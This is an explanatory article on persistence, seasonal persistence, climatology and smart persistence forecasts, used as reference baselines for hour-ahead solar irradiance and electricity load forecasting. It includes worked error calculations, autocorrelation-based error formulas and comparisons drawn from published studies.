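# Persistence forecasts as the yardstick for short-horizon solar and electricity load forecasting

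## What a persistence forecast is

A persistence forecast predicts that the next value of a series will equal the last one measured. If a solar plant delivers 30 megawatts (MW) at 11:00, its persistence forecast for noon is 30 MW. If the load on the surrounding grid, meaning the total electricity demand of its customers, is 4,200 MW at 11:00, the persistence forecast of the load at noon is 4,200 MW. Both forecasts will almost certainly be wrong by some amount. Clouds may cut the plant's output to 12 MW by noon, or the climbing sun may raise it to 32 MW, and the load may rise by about 50 MW. But persistence forecasts need no weather model, no training and no data beyond the last reading.

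Operators sometimes use persistence as their actual forecast. Voyant, Notton and colleagues (2022) note in *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting* that an operator with no measurement history often has no other way to forecast one to six hours ahead. More commonly, researchers use persistence as a yardstick for other models. A trained model is not worth the extra effort if it predicts the noon value no better than a copy of the 11:00 reading does.

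Grid operators need hour-ahead forecasts for dispatch (deciding how much each generator should produce) and balancing (continuously keeping supply equal to demand). Errors in either direction cause problems. Surplus generation adds carbon emissions, and storing electricity is expensive (Bai, Camal and Michiorri, 2024, *Investigation of the Impact of Economic and Social Factors on Energy Demand*). For solar plants, *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (Khan, Bakht and colleagues, 2026) lists the main uses of forecasts up to an hour ahead as ramp control (limiting sudden swings in output), storage dispatch and inverter settings. From one to six hours ahead, the main uses are trading on the same day's power market and scheduling reserves, the spare capacity that covers a shortfall. A one-hour forecast belongs to both ranges, so a battery controller and a power trader may well use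 the same one.

### Four forecasts from one table

Persistence and similar simple forecasts differ only in which past values they copy or average. The table applies four of them to invented loads for a small town on a Monday in January. At 15:00 the load is 60 MW, and the forecaster wants to predict it for the next four hours.

| Hour | Actual load (MW) | Persistence: the 15:00 reading | Daily seasonal persistence: Sunday | Weekly seasonal persistence: last Monday | Climatology: January average for the hour |
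|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16:00 | 63 | 60 | 51 | 61 | 58 |
| 17:00 | 71 | 60 | 58 | 70 | 66 |
| 18:00 | 73 | 60 | 62 | 75 | 69 |
| 19:00 | 65 | 60 | 59 | 66 | 62 |

A persistence forecast repeats the last observed value over the whole forecast period. If y(t) is the reading at time t, the forecast for h hours later is y(t) for every h in that period.

Seasonal persistence, also known as the seasonal naive forecast, repeats the value from the same hour of an earlier cycle. The daily version copies yesterday, y(t + h − 24), and the weekly version copies the same day last week, y(t + h − 168). In this example, yesterday was a Sunday and the offices were shut, so the daily forecast rises and falls at the right times but is 6 to 13 MW too low, while the weekly forecast, which copies last Monday, is much more accurate.

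Copying last week's load can go wrong around public holidays. Britain had an extra one on Monday 8 May 2023, for the coronation of King Charles III. The calendar used by Bai and colleagues' demand model did not include it, so the model treated the day as an ordinary Monday and forecast too much load for the East Midlands. Weekly seasonal persistence would have copied the right kind of day, but only because the previous Monday, 1 May, happened to be a bank holiday too. For 15 May, a working Monday, it would have copied the load from the coronation holiday.

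Climatology is a forecast equal to a long-run average. The simplest version averages every past observation. For electricity demand, Bai and colleagues prefer what they call smart climatology, the average of past readings from the same month and hour, which the last column of the table uses. The values in that column are 3 to 5 MW low because January's weekends lower the average. Meteorologists group past observations in similar ways, and the grouping affects accuracy. In *WeatherBench* (2020), a benchmark for machine-learned weather forecasts, a single all-year average had a typical error of 5.5 degrees for the temperature about 1.5 km above sea level. Using a separate average for each week of the year reduced the error to 3.5 degrees.

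Authors define persistence differently. For solar output, Khan and colleagues normally use it to mean copying yesterday's value from the same hour, and only when the horizon is very short to mean copying the reading one step back. *Novel strategies of Ensemble Model Output Statistics (EMOS)* (2021), a study of wind forecasts, tests two versions, one that repeats the midnight observation and one that repeats the observation from 24 hours before the target. Readers have to check which version a paper uses because the gap can be large. For 16:00 in the table, the two versions give 60 and 51 MW. Solar forecasters also use smart persistence, which corrects the copied value for the movement of the sun.

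### Origin, horizon and resolution

The forecast origin is the moment the forecaster issues the forecast, and the horizon is the time from the origin to the moment being forecast. In the table, the origin is 15:00 and the horizons run from one hour to four. The persistence forecast for 17:00 has a two-hour horizon and is off by 11 MW. A forecaster who waits until 16:00 and repeats that hour's 63 MW has a one-hour forecast for 17:00 that is off by 8 MW. Reissuing the one-hour forecast every hour gives 60, 63, 71 and 73 MW, which is the actual curve shifted one hour later.

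A forecast may use only data that exist at its origin. Khan and colleagues find that many published solar forecasts are really estimates, because they convert the weather measured at some moment into the plant's output at that same moment. Such a model can fill gaps in a record or expose a faulty plant, but it cannot be used to plan the next hour, because nobody has measured that hour's weather yet. The rule also applies to seasonal persistence. A forecast issued this morning for tomorrow at 15:00 cannot copy today's 15:00 value, because that value does not exist yet. The day-ahead reference in Khan and colleagues' own case study avoids this problem by reaching back 48 hours.

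At horizons of whole days, persistence and its seasonal version can coincide. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) gives the example of a ten-day persistence forecast for Vancouver at 18:00 UTC on 29 June 2021, which is the temperature at 18:00 UTC on 19 June. Both times fall at the same point in the daily cycle, so the cycle doesn't affect the comparison. It does affect a one-hour-ahead forecast, because the sun moves and electricity use changes within the hour, for example when people come home and start cooking.

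Resolution is the time between data points, and it sets the length of one forecast step. One step is an hour in hourly data but ten minutes in 10-minute data, where an hour-ahead persistence forecast carries the last reading forward six steps. A small one-step error on 10-minute data is therefore weak evidence of accuracy an hour ahead, and when a paper reports only the number of steps, readers have to work out the horizon themselves.

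Two persistence forecasts from the same origin, for the same target hour, can also differ solely because one uses an hourly average and the other a 10-minute average. Hourly values are often averages over the preceding hour, so the latest one at 15:00 covers 14:00 to 15:00 and its midpoint is half an hour old. The latest 10-minute average covers 14:50 to 15:00, so its midpoint is five minutes old. The 10-minute average is more current but also varies more, since a single passing cloud can last the full ten minutes yet have little effect on the hourly average.

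### Measuring the error

A forecast's error is the actual value minus the forecast. The persistence forecasts in the table have errors of 3, 11, 13 and 5 MW. Three measures summarise these errors.

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the misses, ignoring their sign:

MAE = (3 + 11 + 13 + 5) / 4 = 8 MW

The root mean square error (RMSE) squares each miss, averages the squares and takes the square root:

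RMSE = √((9 + 121 + 169 + 25) / 4) = √81 = 9 MW

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each miss by the actual load before averaging:

MAPE = (3/63 + 11/71 + 13/73 + 5/65) / 4 ≈ 11.4%

Squaring gives large errors extra weight. If the forecast had been perfect for three hours and wrong by 32 MW in the fourth, the MAE would still be 8 MW, but the RMSE would be 16 MW. An operator who can absorb small errors but fears large ones will care more about the RMSE. The choice of measure can also change which forecast wins. Voyant and colleagues recall a standard example in which one set of forecasts minimises squared errors and another minimises absolute errors.

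Percentage errors work well for load, which rarely comes near zero, but badly for solar power. If a plant delivers 0.5 MW at dawn and the forecast was 2 MW, the error is 300%, although the miss hardly matters. At night, the calculation divides by zero. Solar forecasters often divide the RMSE by the plant's installed capacity instead.

### Why a raw error needs a reference

Bai and colleagues' results on electricity demand show how little one can learn from a raw error. They trained the same type of model on past load, calendar and temperature data for five regions of the United Kingdom and Ireland, and for Ireland itself, then averaged its errors over horizons from one to thirty days.

 

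Northern Ireland had a lower RMSE than Ireland in megawatts (54 MW against 154 MW) but a higher one in percentage terms (5.6% against 3.5%). Similarly, the model's error in megawatts was smaller in South Wales than in the East Midlands (103 MW against 136 MW), but the percentage error there was more than twice as large.

Expressing forecast error as a percentage accounts for the size of the load but not for how hard it is to predict. A 5% error would be remarkable for a house but might be poor for a country, because a single oven can double a house's load within a minute, while the use of millions of ovens averages out across a country.

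Climate also affects solar forecast errors, so a lower error doesn't always mean a more skilful forecaster. Suppose one forecaster predicts irradiance, the solar power reaching a surface, with an RMSE of 40 watts per square metre in a desert, and another has an RMSE of 110 on a cloudy coast. If persistence scores 40 in the desert and 160 on the coast, the coastal forecaster has reduced the error by almost a third, while the desert forecaster has not improved on persistence. A skill score expresses the improvement over persistence as a single number.

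The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather forecasting specialists, makes the same distinction between accuracy and skill. It defines accuracy as agreement with what happened, and skill as accuracy relative to an unskilled reference such as chance, persistence or climatology. The reference is needed because some forecasts are accurate only when the weather is easy to predict. As the group points out, someone who predicts a cloudless dry-season day in the Sahara will nearly always be right, but the prediction is of little use to anyone.

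A forecast has to be simple to serve as a reference. Voyant and colleagues ask that it run on whatever data a site has and require no special knowledge to implement. Persistence meets both conditions about as well as any method could.

### From tornadoes to power grids

Weather forecasters saw the need for a reference in 1884, as Murphy (1996) recounts in *The Finley Affair*. That spring, J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado", and 96.6% of them were right. G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right in 98.2% of cases, since only 51 had a tornado. Finley had forecast a tornado 100 times and been right 28 times. Gilbert proposed subtracting the hits expected from random guessing and counting the rest as skill.

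Gilbert compared forecasts with chance. In 1889, H. H. Clayton moved the reference towards climatology, arguing that people know the climate where they live, so forecasts have value only when they beat "well known, or easily ascertained climatic facts".

Comparing a forecast with persistence tests whether the forecast captures change. A team under Jule Charney ran the first computer weather forecasts on the ENIAC machine in 1950, but did not make that comparison at the time. Itompared its four 24-hour forecasts with the real weather maps by eye. Lynch (2008), in *The ENIAC Forecasts*, recreated the forecasts and scored them against persistence. The results depended on the error measure. Persistence had the lower RMSE in three of the four cases, though two were close to ties. The computer forecasts were clearly better in three cases on a score that measures how well a forecast captures gradients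 on the map.

By the 1990s, persistence and climatology were routine reference forecasts. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, describes one or the other as the usual naive reference for a skill score. Machine learning papers still use them. In *WeatherBench*, a forecast system must beat both persistence and weekly climatology to be considered useful, and *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* uses both as its statistical baselines.

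Energy forecasters adopted persistence and climatology with little change, naturally enough, since wind and solar output depend on the weather. Fruh, at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, used 46 years of hourly wind readings from the Scottish coast to study how well an operator could predict a turbine's output a few hours ahead from local data alone, with persistence as one of the methods. Bai and colleagues applied both references to electricity demand, where the weather is only one of several influences.

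For solar radiation, Voyant and colleagues write persistence and climatology as special cases of one equation. The forecast is the long-run average plus a fraction α of the last reading's deviation from that average. If a plant averages 20 MW and now delivers 30 MW, the forecast is 30 MW when α = 1, which is persistence, and 20 MW when α = 0, which is climatology. Persistence works well on a series that varies little but quickly fails on one that is noisy, periodic or trending. Climatology is the better choice when successive readings are statistically unrelated.

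## How autocorrelation sets the error of a last-value forecast

The best value of α, the weight on the last reading's deviation from the average, depends on how closely readings resemble earlier ones. Forecasters measure this with the autocorrelation, the correlation of a series with itself a given number of steps earlier. If a plant's output has an hourly autocorrelation of 0.8 and the plant is now running 10 MW above its average, the best straight-line estimate for the next hour is 8 MW above average.

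The error formulas are simplest for a stationary series, one whose mean, variance and autocorrelations stay the same over time. Raw solar output and electricity load are not stationary, because their averages change with the hour of the day. The formulas still explain much about persistence forecasts, and we can understand the rest by looking at how they fail on real data.

### Three error formulas

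Let m be the mean of the series, V its variance and r its autocorrelation at the forecast horizon h. A climatology forecast always equals m, so its mean square error is V.

A persistence forecast misses by the difference between two readings, y(t + h) − y(t). The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. Both variances are V and the covariance is rV, which gives

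persistence: V + V − 2rV = 2V(1 − r)

Persistence therefore beats climatology only when 2(1 − r) is less than 1, which requires r to exceed 0.5. At long horizons r falls towards zero and the mean square error of persistence approaches 2V, because the error combines the deviations of the old and new readings, which are by then almost uncorrelated. *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024), a study of a partly machine-learned weather model, gives the same limit for RMSE, where persistence starts below climatology and levels off at √2 times the climatology error.

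A weighted average of the two forecasts puts weight a on the last value and 1 − a on the mean. Its mean square error is

V(1 − 2ar + a²) = V(1 − r²) + V(a − r)²

The last term is zero when a = r, so the best weight on the last value is the autocorrelation, and the smallest error is V(1 − r²). Murphy proposed this combination of climatology and persistence as a reference for weather forecasts. Yang (2019), in *Making reference solar forecasts with climatology, persistence, and their optimal convex combination*, worked out how the three methods' errors are related for solar forecasting and found that the autocorrelation at the forecast horizon is the main guide to which reference to use.

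The table shows the RMSE of each forecast for a series with a standard deviation of 10 MW.

| Autocorrelation r | Persistence (MW) | Climatology (MW) | Best weighted average (MW) | Reduction from persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.41 | 10 | 1.41 | 0.3% |
| 0.95 | 3.16 | 10 | 3.12 | 1.3% |
| 0.8 | 6.32 | 10 | 6.00 | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 10.00 | 10 | 8.66 | 13.4% |
| 0.2 | 12.65 | 10 | 9.80 | 22.5% |
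| 0 | 14.14 | 10 | 10.00 | 29.3% |

### How little persistence can leave to gain

Dividing the error of the best weighted average by that of persistence gives V(1 − r²) / 2V(1 − r) = (1 + r)/2. In terms of RMSE, the best forecast multiplies persistence's error by

√((1 + r)/2)

Persistence is hard to beat when autocorrelation is high. If r = 0.95 and a plant is running 10 MW above its mean, the persistence forecast is 10 MW above the mean and the optimal forecast is 9.5 MW above it. That difference of 0.5 MW is small compared with the typical error of about 3 MW.

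The bound holds only if no other information, such as earlier readings, the time of day or the weather, would improve a forecast based on the last value, and if the best forecast is a linear function of that value.

A series meets these conditions if random shocks push it away from its average and it drifts back at a steady rate. Griffies and Bryan (1995) use such a series in *North Atlantic thermohaline circulation predictability in a coupled ocean-atmosphere model* to describe fast changes in a simulated ocean current. If the shocks follow a bell curve, no forecast has a lower mean square error than the weighted average. For a process whose autocorrelation decays over about five years, they calculate that persistence's mean square error reaches half the climatological variance after 1.4 years. The optimal forecast reaches that level after 1.7 years, only a few months later.

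Solar data give a rough check of the formula. Marchesoni-Acland and Alonso-Suárez (2020), in *Intra-day solar irradiation forecast using RLS filters and satellite images*, forecast irradiance at seven sites in Uruguay and southern Brazil from 10-minute readings. They used the clear-sky index, which is the measured irradiance divided by the irradiance expected under a cloudless sky. An hour ahead, repeating the last index had an RMSE of 30.8% of average irradiance. A regression on the last index alone reduced this to 28.9%. The formula gives the same 6.3% reduction for an autocorrelation of about 0.76.

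The cut grew with the horizon and reached 13.3% at 3 hours 40 minutes. According to the formulas, r falls to 0.5 at that horizon and climatology becomes as accurate as persistence. Marchesoni-Acland and Alonso-Suárez compared climatology with a forecast slightly better than persistence, the average of the last few readings, and found that climatology became more accurate at 4 hours 20 minutes.

At these sites, using the last five readings instead of only the last one reduced the hour-ahead error to 27.7%. Adding the average brightness of a satellite image covering about 37 by 31 km reduced it to 23.7%, which is 23% below the error of persistence. The image shows nearby clouds that have not yet reached the sensor, which a formula based only on the sensor's autocorrelation cannot account for.

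Extra readings seem to matter less in hourly data. In *Analysis of persistence-based solar irradiance forecasting benchmarks*, Alonso-Suárez, Aicardi and Marchesoni-Acland (2022) tested forecasts at four sites in one region and found that the climatology-persistence combination had almost the same hourly RMSE as a regression on the last five values. In 10-minute data, the regression was slightly better, but only at the shortest horizons.

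### A sine wave that persistence cannot follow

High autocorrelation does not by itself make persistence hard to beat. Consider a load that follows a perfect sine wave with a period of 24 hours. In one hour the wave moves through 15 degrees, so its hourly autocorrelation is cos 15°, or about 0.966. The bound would allow a forecaster to improve on persistence by only 0.9%. Yet two past readings are enough to forecast the wave with no error at all. If x(t) is the load's deviation from its mean, then

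x(t + 1) = 2 cos(15°) · x(t) − x(t − 1) ≈ 1.932 · x(t) − x(t − 1)

Suppose the load swings 10 MW either side of its mean. It is at the mean at 09:00 and 2.59 MW above it at 10:00. The formula forecasts 1.932 × 2.59 − 0 = 5.0 MW above the mean for 11:00, which is correct. Persistence forecasts 2.59 MW above the mean, which is 2.4 MW too low.

Over whole days, persistence's mean square error is still 2V(1 − r), whatever produces the correlation, but the assumption behind the bound fails. A reading of 2.59 MW above the mean occurs once while the load is rising and once while it is falling, and the forecaster can't tell which from the last value alone.

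Griffies and Bryan found a milder version of this effect in slow ocean oscillations disturbed by random shocks. For an oscillation with a 33-year period that dies away over about ten years, they calculated the forecast from both the current state and its rate of change. The forecast's mean square error took 7.2 years to reach half the climatological variance, compared with 4.4 years for persistence. This advantage is much larger than the few months available in the process without an oscillation.

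### The cycle step and the random change

Solar power and load combine a regular cycle with irregular departures from it. Write each reading as y(t) = m(t) + d(t), where m(t) is now the average for that hour of the day and d(t) is the departure from it. The persistence error then has two parts:

y(t + h) − y(t) = [m(t + h) − m(t)] + [d(t + h) − d(t)]

The first bracket is the cycle step, which anyone can calculate in advance from past data, and the second is the change in the departure, which is at best partly predictable. Because departures average zero at each hour, the mean square error of persistence is the squared cycle step plus the mean square change in the departure.

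In the invented town from the previous section, almost all of hourly persistence's error between 16:00 and 19:00 came from the ordinary evening peak. The load went from 63 MW to 71, 73 and 65 MW, so persistence missed by 8, 2 and −8 MW. The January averages for the same hours were 58, 66, 69 and 62 MW, which gives cycle steps of 8, 3 and −7 MW. Subtracting those steps from the misses leaves errors of 0, −1 and −1 MW.

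A longer invented series shows how raw autocorrelation can mislead. A daily sine wave accounts for 80% of its variance, and random departures from that cycle, with an hourly autocorrelation of 0.8, account for the other 20%. The raw series has an hourly autocorrelation of 0.93, which suggests that no forecast can beat persistence by more than 1.7%. But adding the known change in the cycle to the last reading reduces the RMSE by 23%. Also multiplying the last departure by 0.8 brings the total reduction to 27%. The 5% bound for r = 0.8 still applies to the departures once the cycle has been removed.

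Temperature data from Nancy, in north-eastern France, show the same pattern. Voyant and colleagues forecast the temperature with and without a seasonal adjustment, which divided each reading by the average for that hour of the year. At the shortest horizon they tested, persistence had an RMSE of 8.90% of the mean without the adjustment, and the climatology-persistence combination had 8.85%. With the adjustment, the errors fell to 6.08% and 5.91%. The adjustment therefore reduced the persistence error by about a third, compared with less than 1% from optimally weighting persistence and climatology on the unadjusted data.

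### Autoregression, smoothing and a second lag

Voyant and colleagues compared several forecasts that need autocorrelations but no training. They start from a first-order autoregression, in which the next deviation from the mean equals α times the last one plus random noise. Multiplying both sides by the last deviation and averaging gives α = r, so the model's forecast is the climatology-persistence combination. At r = 0.7, this forecast is 70% of the last value plus 30% of the mean, and its expected mean square error is about half the variance. They warn that real errors will be larger, because measurements contain noise and no real series follows the model exactly.

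Exponential smoothing averages the latest reading with earlier ones, using weights that shrink by a constant factor at each step back. Forecasters usually tune that factor on past data, but Voyant and colleagues set the weight on the latest reading equal to the one-step autocorrelation, r. The forecast then stays close to persistence when r is near 1. When r is lower, older readings get more weight, which reduces the effect of noise in any one reading.

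They also propose a method of their own, ARTU (pronounced "A-R-two"), which uses the last reading and the one h steps before it. Its weights depend on the autocorrelation r at the horizon, the autocorrelation s at twice the horizon, and an assumed ratio of measurement noise to signal. If there is no measurement noise, ordinary least squares gives the earlier reading a weight of

b = (s − r²) / (1 − r²)

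and the mean square error is V(1 − r²)(1 − b²). The earlier reading is useless when s = r², which is exactly what happens in a first-order autoregression. In Voyant and colleagues' example, r is 0.4 and s is 0.3. With noise at 1% of the signal's variance, the forecast is 0.33 times the last reading plus 0.16 times the one before and 0.51 times the mean. By the least-squares formula, the second reading lowers the RMSE by only about 1.4%.

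The sine wave is the opposite extreme. Its two-hour autocorrelation is cos 30°, or 0.866, whereas a first-order autoregression with the same one-hour autocorrelation would have 0.933. The formula gives b = −1, and the error is zero. A forecaster who looked only at the one-hour autocorrelation would miss this. ARTU could not produce the exact sine-wave forecast, because Voyant and colleagues build its weights from the sum and product of two real numbers, and no two real numbers have a sum of 1.93 and a product of 1.

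### Hour-ahead errors in Corsica and elsewhere

Voyant and colleagues' main test used hourly irradiance from Ajaccio, on the west coast of Corsica. They applied every method to the clear-sky index, converted the forecasts back to irradiance and scored only daytime hours. "Persistence" here means repeating the last index value, so the forecast already accounts for the sun's movement. The table gives errors as percentages of average irradiance. The ARTU row assumes 5% measurement noise, and the last row covers a simple average of the persistence, combination, smoothing and ARTU forecasts.

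| Method | RMSE, 1 hour | MAE, 1 hour | RMSE, 6 hours | RMSE, 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence of the clear-sky index | 22.1 | 11.9 | 55.0 | 49.3 |
| Climatology | 70.6 | 60.7 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| Climatology-persistence combination | 21.3 | 13.9 | 34.0 | 34.8 |
| Exponential smoothing | 22.4 | 13.3 | 37.0 | 36.9 |
| ARTU | 21.3 | 13.9 | 33.9 | 34.8 |
| Average of four methods | 20.5 | 12.4 | 36.5 | 36.3 |

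For forecasts one hour ahead, the combination beat persistence by 3.6% in RMSE, and ARTU gave no improvement. A neural network that Voyant and colleagues cite for the same data had an error slightly below 20%, about a tenth lower than that of persistence. Averaging four simple forecasts achieved most of that gain.

At ten hours the last reading should carry little information, so the combination's error should be close to climatology's, but it is half as large (34.8% against 70.8%). The climatology figure looks like the error of a plain irradiance average that ignores the time of day. The combination's error is probably a better estimate of what an average clear-sky index achieves, and persistence's 49.3% is almost exactly √2 times as large, as the theory predicts when r is zero. If 34.8% is the right estimate, the one-hour persistence error implies an autocorrelation of about 0.8. The formula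 would then predict a 5% improvement from the combination, not far from the actual 3.6%.

Persistence had the lowest MAE of any method an hour ahead, and the combination's was 17% higher. On a cloudless day the index barely changes, so persistence is nearly right every hour, while the combination pulls each forecast towards a cloudier average and comes out slightly too low. That pull reduces the large errors that occur when clouds arrive, and RMSE gives those errors most of the weight because it squares them. Marchesoni-Acland and Alonso-Suárez describe the same tendency in their own regressions. In the later South American comparison, Alonso-Suárez and colleagues found that repeating the index remained competitive in MAE up to about three hours ahead. The bound √((1 + r)/2) applies to RMSE and doesn't indicate how easily a model can beat persistence on MAE.

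Voyant and colleagues repeated the test in Bastia, Nancy, Melbourne and Le Raizet in Guadeloupe, averaging scaled absolute errors over horizons from one to ten hours. The combination's advantage over persistence ranged from 1% in Nancy to 27% in Le Raizet. ARTU improved on the combination at every site, by at most 1.3%. Exponential smoothing had the lowest error in Nancy, which Voyant and colleagues attributed to a less accurate clear-sky model there.

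### Where the stationarity assumption breaks

Dividing by clear-sky irradiance removes much of the daily cycle. In a sample of 100 readings from Ajaccio, the autocorrelation at a lag of one day was 0.62 for raw irradiance, above the limit of 0.40 in Voyant and colleagues' test for seasonality. For the clear-sky index it was 0.18, below the limit of 0.29. But a series can pass this test even if its variance changes with the hour of the day.

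The six-hour errors at Ajaccio suggest this is happening. Persistence's RMSE there is 1.62 times the combination's, but in a stationary series the ratio cannot exceed √2 (about 1.41) unless the autocorrelation is negative. A likely cause is noise in the index when the morning sun is low, because the index is then a ratio of two small numbers. A persistence forecast carries that noise forward and multiplies it by the strong clear-sky irradiance of midday.

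The formulas fail more badly on 15-minute data from the Greek island of Tilos, where the sensor was tilted at 30 degrees. One step ahead, persistence had an RMSE of 13.5% and the combination 19.3%. This should not happen with a well-chosen weight, since a weight of 1 turns the combination into persistence. Voyant and colleagues cite the short interval between readings as the reason, but a short interval should raise the autocorrelation and make the two forecasts more alike. Perhaps a few extreme index values near sunrise and sunset lowered the estimated autocorrelation. At 150 minutes, persistence had the larger error, at 117% compared with 26% for the combination. A stationary series would need an autocorrelation of about −0.9 to produce that gap.

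ARTU is also vulnerable, because it relies on two autocorrelations. On the Nancy temperatures without seasonal adjustment, its error at the shortest horizon was 17.2%, nearly twice that of persistence. The simple theory did better on wind speed at Nancy, which has little daily cycle and an autocorrelation that decays roughly exponentially. The combination beat persistence by 10% at the shortest horizon, and at the longest, persistence's error was 1.39 times that of the combination, close to √2.

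One remedy is to let the mean, variance and correlation vary with the hour. Voyant, Banes and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry-Constrained Forecasting of Periodically Correlated Energy Processes*, derive a version of the combination for such series. It averages the last reading with the usual value for the target hour. If ρ is the correlation between departures at the two hours, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations at the origin and the target, the best weight on the last reading is

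ρσ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + [m(t + h) − m(t)]²)

A large cycle step makes the last reading a poor predictor, so its weight falls. If departures have a standard deviation of 5 MW at both hours and a correlation of 0.8, a cycle step of 8 MW lowers the weight from 0.8 to 0.22. The RMSE is then 4.5 MW, compared with 8.6 MW for persistence. But the formula still uses the raw reading, which includes the cycle. Adding 0.8 times the last departure to the usual value for the target hour gives an RMSE of 3.0 MW from the same statistics.

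Voyant, Banes and colleagues also blend the last reading with yesterday's reading for the target hour. In its simplest form, the blend gives the last reading a weight of (1 + ρ)/2. They derive this weight by assuming a constant mean and variance, so whether it works on cyclical data has to be tested. They tested it on half-hourly irradiance from 68 stations in Spain, using two years of data to estimate the statistics and a third year to score forecasts from 30 minutes to six hours ahead. The methods that allowed for the daily cycle beat their plain counterparts, and the gap widened with the horizon. A small neural network had the lowest average error at every horizon. It learned from the same two years of data and based each forecast on the previous 48 hours of irradiance, without a clear-sky model.

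## Persistence for solar power: correcting for the sun's position

On a cloudless day, raw persistence is too low all morning and too high all afternoon, even though the weather doesn't change. For example, on an equinox day at 40 degrees north, the sun rises at 06:00 and irradiance peaks at 766 W/m² at noon, assuming irradiance is proportional to the sine of the sun's elevation.

| Time | Irradiance (W/m²) | Miss of raw persistence, one hour ahead (W/m²) |
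|---|---|---|
| 07:00 | 198 | 198 |
| 08:00 | 383 | 185 |
| 09:00 | 542 | 159 |
| 10:00 | 663 | 121 |
| 11:00 | 740 | 77 |
| 12:00 | 766 | 26 |

In the afternoon, the same errors occur in reverse order and with the opposite sign. At 17:00, raw persistence forecasts 198 W/m² for 18:00, when the sun is setting.

In *On the Importance of Clearsky Model in Short-Term Solar Radiation Forecasting*, Voyant, Despotovic and colleagues (2025) ranked ten forecasting methods on half-hourly irradiance from 76 Spanish stations, at horizons from 30 minutes to several hours. Raw persistence came last, behind even a forecast that always assumed clear skies, though Spain's sunny climate favours that assumption.

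### Building smart persistence

Smart persistence removes the predictable part of this error in four steps. Suppose a sensor measures 400 W/m² and the forecaster wants to predict the value an hour later.

1. Compute the clear-sky irradiance for both times. Here a clear-sky model gives 500 W/m² now and 650 in an hour.
2. Divide the measurement by the current clear-sky value. The result, 400/500 = 0.8, is the clear-sky index.
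3. Assume that the index will still be 0.8 in an hour.
4. Multiply it by the clear-sky value for that hour, which gives 0.8 × 650 = 520 W/m².

If G is measured irradiance and C is clear-sky irradiance, the forecast is

G(t) / C(t) × C(t + h)

Suppose the outcome is 540 W/m². Raw persistence misses by 140 W/m² and smart persistence by 20. The climbing sun accounts for 120 of the 140 (0.8 × 150), and slightly thinner cloud accounts for the other 20. *Time series modeling and large scale global solar radiation forecasting* (2014) calls the same formula "scaled persistence" and credits it to Sfetsos and Coonick in 2000.

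A forecaster could instead add the 150 W/m² rise in clear-sky irradiance to the last reading. That gives 550, which happens to be closer in this example. But cloud blocks a share of the sunlight, so adding works badly under thick cloud. If the sensor reads only 50 W/m² when the clear-sky value is 500, adding gives 200 for the next hour and multiplying gives 65. In the afternoon, adding the change in clear-sky irradiance can produce a negative forecast. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *A Retrospective Study of Multiscale Power Residuals and Clear-sky-index Persistence* that the two corrections can agree near noon but diverge sharply when the sun is rising or sinking.

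### What the forecast assumes about clouds

Smart persistence assumes that the share of clear-sky irradiance reaching the sensor will be the same at the target time as when the forecast is made. The clouds can move, as long as the ones that replace them let through as much light.

The size of the forecast error is therefore the clear-sky irradiance at the target time multiplied by the change in the index. The error is small in a clear hour, when the index stays near 1, and under an even layer of cloud. For example, if the index under cloud rises from 0.20 to 0.25 while the clear-sky irradiance is 650 W/m², the forecast is only 33 W/m² too low.

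Broken cloud is much harder to forecast. The index can exceed 1, mainly because clouds reflect extra sunlight onto the sensor, which *Benchmarking Deep Learning Methods for Irradiance Estimation from Sky Images* (2025) calls overirradiance. If the index is 1.1 between two clouds and 0.3 an hour later under a cloud, smart persistence misses by 520 W/m² at the same clear-sky value.

Most of the possible improvement in RMSE is in hours of broken cloud. Suppose that over ten hours smart persistence has errors of 10 W/m² in five clear hours, 30 W/m² in three overcast hours and 200 W/m² in two hours of broken cloud. Its RMSE is 91 W/m². Forecasting the eight clear and overcast hours perfectly would alone reduce the RMSE by only 2%, while halving the errors in the two hours of broken cloud would alone reduce it by 47%.

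The differences in error between climates fit this explanation. Solcast, a company that sells solar forecasts, tested smart persistence on hourly irradiance at 33 sites from April 2020 to March 2021. The table gives the RMSE as a percentage of average irradiance. These figures include night hours, so they are not directly comparable with the daytime errors elsewhere in this section.

| Climate | Sites | 1 hour ahead | 2 hours ahead | 24 hours ahead |
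|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical or subtropical, arid or semi-arid | 11 | 14.3 | 18.6 | 26.6 |
| Tropical or subtropical, humid | 7 | 26.5 | 33.1 | 55.4 |
| Temperate, arid or semi-arid | 7 | 26.7 | 33.1 | 52.0 |
| Temperate, humid | 8 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 63.0 |

The one-hour error ranged from 8.1% to 41.0% across individual sites. The dry temperate sites had almost the same one-hour error as the humid ones, so low rainfall alone does not make a site easy to forecast.

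### Sunrise, night and clear-sky errors

At night the measured and clear-sky irradiance are both zero, so the index is undefined and the first forecast of the morning needs a substitute. Sun and colleagues' forecasting model, which has smart persistence as one component, uses the index from the last valid daylight reading. A forecast made before sunrise therefore relies on cloud conditions from the previous evening.

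Just after sunrise the index is defined, but small errors distort it. On the equinox day above, clear-sky irradiance is 50 W/m² at 06:15 and 246 W/m² at 07:15, so a sensor error of 5 W/m² at 06:15 becomes a forecast error of about 25 W/m² an hour later. In the evening clear-sky irradiance is falling, so an error at 16:45 shrinks to about a fifth of its size in the forecast for 17:45.

Sun and colleagues limit the morning problem by never dividing by less than 5% of a plant's capacity and by capping the ratio at 1.5. If a plant produces 3% of its capacity when the clear-sky value is 2%, the ratio is 0.6 (3/5) instead of 1.5 (3/2).

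Timing errors also distort the forecast most when the sun is low. If the clear-sky model runs ten minutes ahead of the sensor's clock on the cloudless equinox day, the forecast issued at 06:15 is 167 W/m² instead of 246 W/m². The same mismatch lowers the forecast issued at 09:00 by only 12 W/m².

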